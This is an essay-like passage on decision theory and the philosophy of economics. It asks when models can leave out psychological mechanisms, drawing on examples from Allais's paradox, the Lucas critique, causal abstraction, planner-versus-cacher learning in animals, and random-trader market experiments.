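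Vague desires can also break the axioms. Suppose a woman who only wants a tasteful flat is choosing from a long row of them, identical except that each has slightly more tasteful fittings than the one before. The difference between neighbouring flats is too small to matter to her, so she is indifferent between each flat and the next, but she clearly prefers the last to the first. To have consistent preferences, she has to draw a line between the flats that count as tasteful and those that don't, and she could draw it anywhere among the flats where this is unclear.

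Thoma hypothesizes that attitudes to risk are often imprecise in the same way. She uses a problem that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, with the prizes adjusted for inflation. In it, someone draws one of a hundred tickets.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: bolder lottery | €250 million | €1.25 billion | nothing |
| First choice: safer lottery | €250 million | €250 million | €250 million |
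| Second choice: bolder lottery | nothing | €1.25 billion | nothing |
| Second choice: safer lottery | nothing | €250 million | €250 million |

As with the money managers' bets on the Dow Jones index, the two choices differ only in a prize that both lotteries share, so an expected utility maximiser who cares only about the money will take the safer lottery both times or the riskier one both times. Many people take the safer lottery first and the riskier one second. They could become consistent by changing either answer, but changing the second would make them more cautious than changing the first. Thoma thinks there is often no psychological fact about which change would be truer to them.

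Thoma uses the term "precision fallacy" for the inference that, since people ought to have precise preferences, we can measure their welfare precisely. In practice, if a policymaker picks the healthier or less risk-averse way of making someone's preferences consistent, the policymaker's own values settle what the person's preferences left open. She suggests either admitting this or using a method that leaves some comparisons unsettled, such as Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel's. Roughly, their method ranks one option above another if the person consistently prefers it. If the preference changes with the context, the method gives no ranking unless we can identify a mistake.

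Giving the flat-hunter exact utilities is less of a problem for predicting her choices, because the predictions will be poor mainly when the utilities of two flats are close. But exact utilities would be false as a description of her desires. We could describe her with a set of utility functions, as some philosophers do, and attribute to her only the preferences that all the functions share. Every function in the set would rank the largest flat in the second building above the first flat, but the functions would differ on the smaller ones.

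Chater is partly right, since sometimes there is no answer to what someone prefers, however we ask. But that doesn't mean she has no preferences. If she would favour the largest flat whichever one she saw first, and whether the agent asked her to choose a flat or to name a rent for each, we have good reason to think that she wants it more than the others. Decision theory can then describe her desire, even though it can't give it an exact number.

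## When leaving out the mechanism does no harm

The woman looking for a flat may favour the largest one in every test we try, but we can only try a few. Anyone who applies decision theory has seen some choices and hopes the model will fit others. In *Why Look Under the Hood?* (2012, first published in 1992), Hausman compares this with buying a used car.

Hausman thinks a simple argument has persuaded many economists to accept Friedman's defence of unrealistic assumptions. A good theory correctly predicts what economists built it to predict, so only those predictions can test it. He compares this to arguing that because a good used car is safe, comfortable and cheap to run, driving it is the only way to judge it, and nothing a mechanic finds under the bonnet could matter.

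Hausman compares testing a theory by its predictions to test-driving a car before buying it. If we could drive the car for its whole future before paying, we would have no reason to look at the engine. But a test drive is only a small sample of the car's performance, and a mechanic can tell us more, especially if the car has broken down or we plan to use it in new conditions. Hausman accepts that some faults don't matter. A broken air conditioner makes no difference in Alaska, and economists who study grain markets can safely assume that grain is infinitely divisible. An inspection also matters less if we know that the car has run for seven years without trouble. But economic data are harder to interpret than a test drive, so he thinks it is more important to check a theory's assumptions.

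This argument applies even to a forecaster who has no interest in psychology for its own sake. Suppose she has correctly predicted nearly all the walker's choices over a winter. Her record is good evidence that she can predict the walker's choices on other winter mornings in the same house. But if the walker moves to a flat where she keeps her umbrella in a cupboard, the forecaster needs to know whether the walker thinks about the weather or just responds to the sight of the door.

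Simon (1963), in *Problems of Methodology*, argued that nobody had observed whether real firms were in their most profitable positions. Friedman's followers could admit that business owners don't calculate the most profitable course of action, as long as prices and quantities end up where they would if the owners did. But to check this, an observer would first have to work out what the most profitable positions were, which the firms themselves couldn't do. Simon concluded that economists should find true assumptions about how people decide and build a theory of markets on them.

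He also proposed replacing Friedman's tolerance of unrealistic assumptions with the principle that a theory's conclusions will be approximately right if real conditions are close enough to the ones it assumes. This explains why the formula for falling in a vacuum works for a ball dropped in air but fails for a feather. How close the conditions must be still depends on the purpose, because a small error in estimating someone's utilities can reverse the prediction of her choice when two options are nearly tied.

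### When a policy changes the behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas gave a similar warning, now known as the Lucas critique, about predicting the effects of government policy. People's decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do. If a new policy changes their expectations, they may stop behaving as they did under the old one.

Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a percentage point for every point of unexpected inflation:

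unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

For years people have expected inflation of 2 per cent, while actual inflation has varied unpredictably around that figure. An economist finds that the formula unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation fits the records perfectly. A government that relied on it might raise inflation to 6 per cent to bring unemployment down to 3 per cent. But once people understand the new policy, they will expect inflation of 6 per cent, and unemployment will return to 5 per cent. The classic example of this mistake is treating the Phillips curve, an observed relation between inflation and unemployment, as a trade-off that governments could exploit.

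Decision theory offers a partial remedy, because it separates what people believe from what they want. If a policy changes only people's beliefs, a forecaster can keep their utilities and change their probabilities. But she needs the right utilities. Otherwise, she might expect the two walkers who made the same choices to respond alike to a new weather forecast. She also has to assume that the policy won't change what people want.

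She still doesn't need a complete theory of the mind. Economists originally called a relationship *structural* if it stayed the same under a certain class of policy changes. In 1953 Jacob Marschak observed that economists can often answer a policy question without knowing every quantity in the underlying model. They may need only some combination of those quantities that the policy leaves unchanged. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, calls this Marschak's maxim.

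Suppose a shop sells 80 cheeses a day at £4, 70 at £5 and 60 at £6. It now charges £4, and the government adds a £1 tax. The shop can expect to sell 70 cheeses without knowing its customers' utilities, or even whether they have any. It only has to assume that customers treat a pound of tax like any other pound on the price. If the shop added the tax at the till and nobody noticed, it would still sell 80. If the government instead gave every customer a £5 voucher, these sales records wouldn't be enough to predict what would happen.

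McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, use similar reasoning to predict what would happen if a central bank set interest rates by a different rule. They assume that people care only about current and expected future interest rates, not why the bank chose them. An economist can then look at how people responded when the bank unexpectedly changed rates or announced a future change. By combining enough different surprises, she can reproduce the rates people would expect under the new rule, and so predict its effects without modelling how anyone decides.

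The method also requires a surprise's effect to be proportional to its size. McKay and Wolf had evidence on only two kinds of surprise, one that changed interest rates briefly and one that changed them more gradually. These were enough to approximate several rules well, though not a rule that kept the interest rate fixed. The main assumption fails if the bank knows something the public doesn't. People may then take a rate rise as news about the economy, and what they learn from it will depend on the rule they think the bank is following.

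McKay and Wolf therefore leave out nearly all of psychology, but they still assume that only expected interest rates matter to people. If that assumption is false, more evidence about past surprises won't fix the prediction.

### Two tests for leaving out details

The philosopher James Woodward gives a more general account of when we can ignore details. For example, suppose that a pigeon pecks only at red targets. If we change the target from scarlet to green, the pigeon stops pecking, so the exact shade can make a difference. But if we know that the target is red, we don't also need to know whether it is scarlet or crimson.

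Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, calls this *conditional irrelevance*. Some details are irrelevant to a result, given certain higher-level facts, if three things are true:

- Changing the higher-level facts can change the result.
- Changing the details can change the result.
- Once we hold the higher-level facts fixed, changing the details in any way consistent with them makes no further difference to the result.

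Whether a detail matters depends on the result we want to explain. The difference between scarlet and crimson doesn't affect whether the pigeon pecks, but it may affect how cells in the pigeon's eyes respond.

Woodward points out that conditional irrelevance is much stronger than the claim that different mechanisms can produce the same higher-level state. That claim requires only some differences between mechanisms to be harmless, whereas conditional irrelevance requires all of them to be. The side-blotched lizards and the children playing rock-paper-scissors show that at least two mechanisms can produce the same pattern, but not that a third would.

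Complete irrelevance may be rare, so Woodward also allows a weaker version, in which the details make no difference in almost all cases, or within the range of cases likely to arise. We can predict a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume for nearly every possible arrangement of its molecules. *Autonomy generalised* extends his idea to cases where some details matter and others don't. This version seems the most realistic for decision theory. Given someone's utilities and probabilities, it may not matter which part of her brain she uses to choose, but it may matter whether she plans or relies on habit.

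Woodward claims only that leaving out irrelevant details makes an explanation no worse, even if we could have included them. This is enough to justify treating the mechanism as a black box, which Thoma thinks has several practical advantages for economists.

Work on *causal abstraction* provides a similar test for whole models. We start with a detailed model of a system, a simpler model, and a translation from one to the other. The translation has to cover both the states of the system and the changes we might make to it. We can then predict the effect of a change in two ways. We can make the change in the detailed model, see what happens and simplify the result. Or we can translate the change into the simpler model first and see what happens there. As *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains, the two routes must always lead to the same result. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in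 *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the detailed model, H is the simpler one, and i is a change to L. The function ω translates i into a change to H, Run gives the state that results from a change, and τ translates the resulting state of L into a state of H. Geiger and colleagues use this condition to say when a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a particular computation.

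A model can pass this test for some changes and fail it for others. In an example from *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), the detailed model includes an object's velocity, height and mass, and the simpler one includes only its energy. The simpler model is adequate if we don't allow changes to the mass. Suppose we do, and set the mass to 2 kilograms while keeping the velocity and height the same. This doubles the energy of an object that had a mass of 1 kilogram and halves the energy of one that had a mass of 4 kilograms, so someone who knew only the object's original energy couldn't predict its new energy.

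### The lever and the chain

We can apply both tests to the difference between planning and caching. An animal can press a lever to get a food pellet, which is worth 10 to it, or pull a chain to get some sugar, which is worth 6. A *planner* knows what each action produces and how much it currently wants each result, so it presses the lever. A *cacher* stores only a value of 10 for pressing the lever and 6 for pulling the chain, and it also presses the lever.

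Suppose we make the pellets worthless by letting each animal eat some in another room and then making it ill. The planner compares 0 for the lever with 6 for the chain, so it pulls the chain as soon as it gets the chance. The cacher still compares 10 with 6, so it presses the lever.

If the lever keeps producing pellets, the cacher will eventually learn. Each press brings a reward of 0, so if the cacher's learning rate is 0.1, the stored value falls by a tenth each time. Over five presses it drops from 10 to 9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56 and then 5.90. That is below 6, so the cacher now pulls the chain.

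Other changes have different effects:

| Change | Planner | Cacher | Can we ignore the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take away the lever | pulls chain | pulls chain | Yes |
| Make pellets worth 7 | presses lever | presses lever | Yes |
| Make pellets worth 0 and test at once | pulls chain | presses lever | No |
| Make pellets worth 0 and test after five more presses | pulls chain | pulls chain | Yes |
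| Make sugar worth 12 | pulls chain | presses lever | No |

Retraining may not help with the last change. The cacher never pulls the chain while the lever has the higher stored value, so it never learns that sugar has become more valuable. To learn this, it would have to pull the chain occasionally despite the chain's lower stored value.

Suppose our simple model assigns one utility to pellets and another to sugar, and predicts that the animal will do whatever produces the food with the higher utility. This model is a good abstraction of the planner for every change in the table. It is a good abstraction of the cacher only if we exclude sudden changes that reverse the order of the two foods. A forecaster who expects no such changes can treat the two animals as the same. She can also do this if she expects only the pellets to lose value and cares only about what the animals do after the cacher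 has had time to learn. But if the sugar instead rises in value above the pellets, the two animals may behave differently indefinitely.

The cacher would pass the whole test if we instead translated "the utility of a pellet" as the number stored for the lever. Making the animal ill doesn't change that number, so the model would correctly predict that the animal will keep pressing. But the utility would no longer measure how much the animal wants pellets, because a sick cacher might press the lever and leave the pellet uneaten.

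This is why Geiger and colleagues worry about which translations we should allow. On early accounts of computation, a system ran a program if some mapping existed between its physical states and the program's steps. Critics argued that almost anything would then count as running the program. If we allow translations too freely, we will also be too quick to say that a state represents something. A forecaster can accept any translation that predicts choices correctly, but to explain desires with decision theory, we need a translation that matches the utility of a pellet to a state that has something to do with pellets.

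### Did the two animals want the same thing?

Before the illness, both animals pressed the lever and would have pulled the chain if we had taken the lever away. We might naturally ask whether they had the same desire then.

For a functionalist, whether the two animals had the same desire depends on which causal role makes a state a desire. On the narrowest of the roles Clarke distinguishes, a person's utilities only have to combine with her probabilities and the available options to produce her choices. Wider roles add other causes and effects. For example, someone who wants to hear Aerosmith may be disappointed to hear Beyoncé instead, and may lose the taste for Aerosmith if she makes new friends. On the narrowest role, the two animals had the same desire, because they would have made the same choices whichever of the lever and the chain were available. If the role also requires the state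 to change when the food becomes less attractive, they had different desires even before we changed anything, just as a glass can be more fragile than a plastic cup although nobody has dropped either.

The critic replies that nothing tells us which role to use. Clarke argues that everyday psychology doesn't settle this. Take the belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism. On one plausible theory, a state counts as this belief only if testimony from medical experts can affect it, but on another, someone can have the belief and ignore every expert. Desires raise the same difficulty. If a desire had to change as soon as its object became unattractive, Dickinson wouldn't have wanted melon when he went back to the stall the day after melon had made him sick, but he clearly did.

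A better requirement is that the state be about the food and not just about one way of getting it. We can test this before making either animal ill. We show both animals that a new button releases pellets, without letting them press it, and then take the lever away. The planner should press the button, because it wants pellets more than sugar. The cacher has no stored value for the button, so it will have no reason to choose the button over the chain. Dickinson would presumably have passed a similar test by going to a different melon stall if his usual one had been closed.

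The critic can point out that the button only reveals another pattern of choice. Clarke's dilemma was that functionalism adds little to a description of such patterns unless it includes risky claims about the brain. That is no problem for a forecaster, who can add the button to the list of situations in which the animals differ. Someone who wants to explain the planner's desire has to claim that a single state leads it to press both the lever and the button.

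This claim is risky, but it doesn't require us to say in advance where the state is. We could look for ways of interfering with the planner that affected both actions together. Experiments on brain damage give some reason to hope we would find them, since damage to one area left rats pressing a lever but made them insensitive to whether the food had lost its value. So it seems right to say that the planner and the cacher wanted different things, or that only the planner wanted pellets, even while they made the same choices.

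### Markets where reasoning hardly matters

Some predictions depend little on how people decide. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that people will buy less of something on average when its price rises, even if they choose at random. Suppose each shopper has $10 to spend on bread and cheese, which both cost $1 a piece, and spends it all, with every possible split equally likely. Shoppers will buy between 0 and 10 pieces of cheese, and 5 on average. If the price of cheese rises to $2, they can afford at most 5 pieces and will buy 2.5 on average.

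Someone who maximised the amount of bread multiplied by the amount of cheese would buy exactly 5 pieces at the lower price and 2.5 at the higher one. So the crowd behaves as if it maximised a utility function, although nobody in it has one. A cheese seller can use that function to predict total sales after a change in price or in how much people have to spend. She can't use it to predict what one shopper will buy or how the crowd will respond to a warning that cheese is unhealthy, or to explain why anyone wanted cheese.

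Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder found something similar in 1993 with computer programs that traded in an artificial market. The programs made random bids and offers and learned nothing from the results. When Gode and Sunder stopped them from buying an item for more than it was worth to them or selling it for less than it cost them, the market achieved nearly 100 per cent of the possible gains from trade.

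For example, if a buyer values an item at £10 and the seller's cost is £4, a trade at £5 gains the buyer £5 and the seller £1, while a trade at £9 gains the buyer £1 and the seller £5. The total gain is £6 either way, so random prices don't reduce it. Some trades do waste part of the possible gain, such as when the buyer deals with a seller whose cost is £8. But the ban on losses rules out the worst trades, and traders who can gain the most have the widest range of acceptable prices.

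The total gain therefore hardly depends on how the traders think, but each trader's share depends on the price. Prices across the market can also depend on how the traders think. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed in 1997 that random traders' prices come close to the level economists would predict only when supply and demand have certain shapes.

These experiments partly answer Simon's complaint that nobody could tell whether firms were in the best position. Gode and Sunder assigned the values and costs themselves, so they could compare the market's result with the best possible one. The experiments also support Simon's suggestion that economists should study what connects individuals to markets. The rules of trading mostly determined how close the market came to the best result, so a forecaster who left out the traders' psychology and got the rules wrong would have predicted badly.

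### Animals that show how they choose

Biologists often predict what an animal will do by working out which behaviour would leave it with the most offspring. They assume that natural selection has produced some mechanism for that behaviour, and leave out the genes and psychological processes involved. This assumption is called the *behavioural gambit*, and *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* says that it has often been successful in particular environments.

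Probability matching is an exception. Suppose option A produces food 70 per cent of the time and option B produces the same food 30 per cent. An animal that always chooses A will get food on 70 per cent of its tries. But many animals choose A about 70 per cent of the time and B about 30 per cent, so they get food on only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 per cent. Selection may have favoured a way of learning that works well in general, with matching as a side effect.

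Experiments on starlings provide an even clearer case. In 2004 Barnaby Marsh, Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Alex Kacelnik trained starlings to use two equally good sources of food. The birds encountered one source only when hungry and the other only after eating. When they could later choose, they preferred the source they had used when hungry, whether or not they were hungry at the time.

Caching would explain this. Suppose the food is worth 8 to a hungry starling and 5 to one that has just eaten. A starling that stores these numbers will value the source it used when hungry at 8 and the source it used after eating at 5, and will keep choosing the first. A planner would know that both sources gave the same food and would have no reason to prefer either. A biologist who looked only at how much food each source provided would wrongly predict no preference.

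Evidence about the mechanism can also improve predictions directly. In 2008 Martin Shapiro, Steven Siller and Kacelnik measured how quickly starlings took each of two options when it appeared alone, and found that this predicted which one the birds would choose when offered both. Wild starlings may usually find one piece of food at a time, so their way of choosing may have developed mainly for deciding whether to take something or keep looking.

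*Game theory in biology*, a review from 2023, recommends building more realistic mechanisms into biologists' models for a related reason. Animals may use simple rules that work reasonably well in complicated surroundings but aren't ideal in every situation. In social behaviour, how other animals decide is a large part of those surroundings, so a strategy that would be best against an ideal opponent might do badly against a real one.

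An ideal strategy can still be useful for predicting the behaviour of animals that follow a simpler rule. *Approximating Optimal Behavioural Strategies Down to Rules-of-Thumb* (Rands, 2011) compares the very complicated ideal behaviour of two animals looking for food together with the behaviour of simulated animals that follow a much simpler rule. Biologists can use comparisons like this to find out when the rule and the ideal strategy lead to different behaviour.

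Even when the gambit succeeds, we can't use it to infer what an animal believes or wants. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games* points out that selection acts on behaviour, and that different states of mind can produce the same behaviour. A man might ask a woman on a date because he overestimates how attractive he is, or he might know that he isn't very attractive and ask anyway. For example, he could think he has a 0.5 chance of success and value success at 10, or think he has a 0.1 chance and value success at 50. Asking has an expected utility of 5 in both cases, so selection that favoured asking wouldn't favour one state of mind over the other.

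These cases suggest different conditions for the two uses of decision theory:

| | Predicting choices | Explaining beliefs and desires |
|---|---|---|
| What the model must get right | The choices or totals that the forecaster cares about | The choices and the states that produce them |
| Changes for which it must work | Those likely to occur while the forecaster is using it | Those that alter a belief or desire, even if nobody expects them to occur |
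| What its numbers can stand for | Anything that leads to the right predictions | States that are about the right things, such as pellets and not just the lever |
| What it can leave out | Details that make no further difference to those choices or totals | What the states are made of and where they are, but not whether they exist or caused the action |
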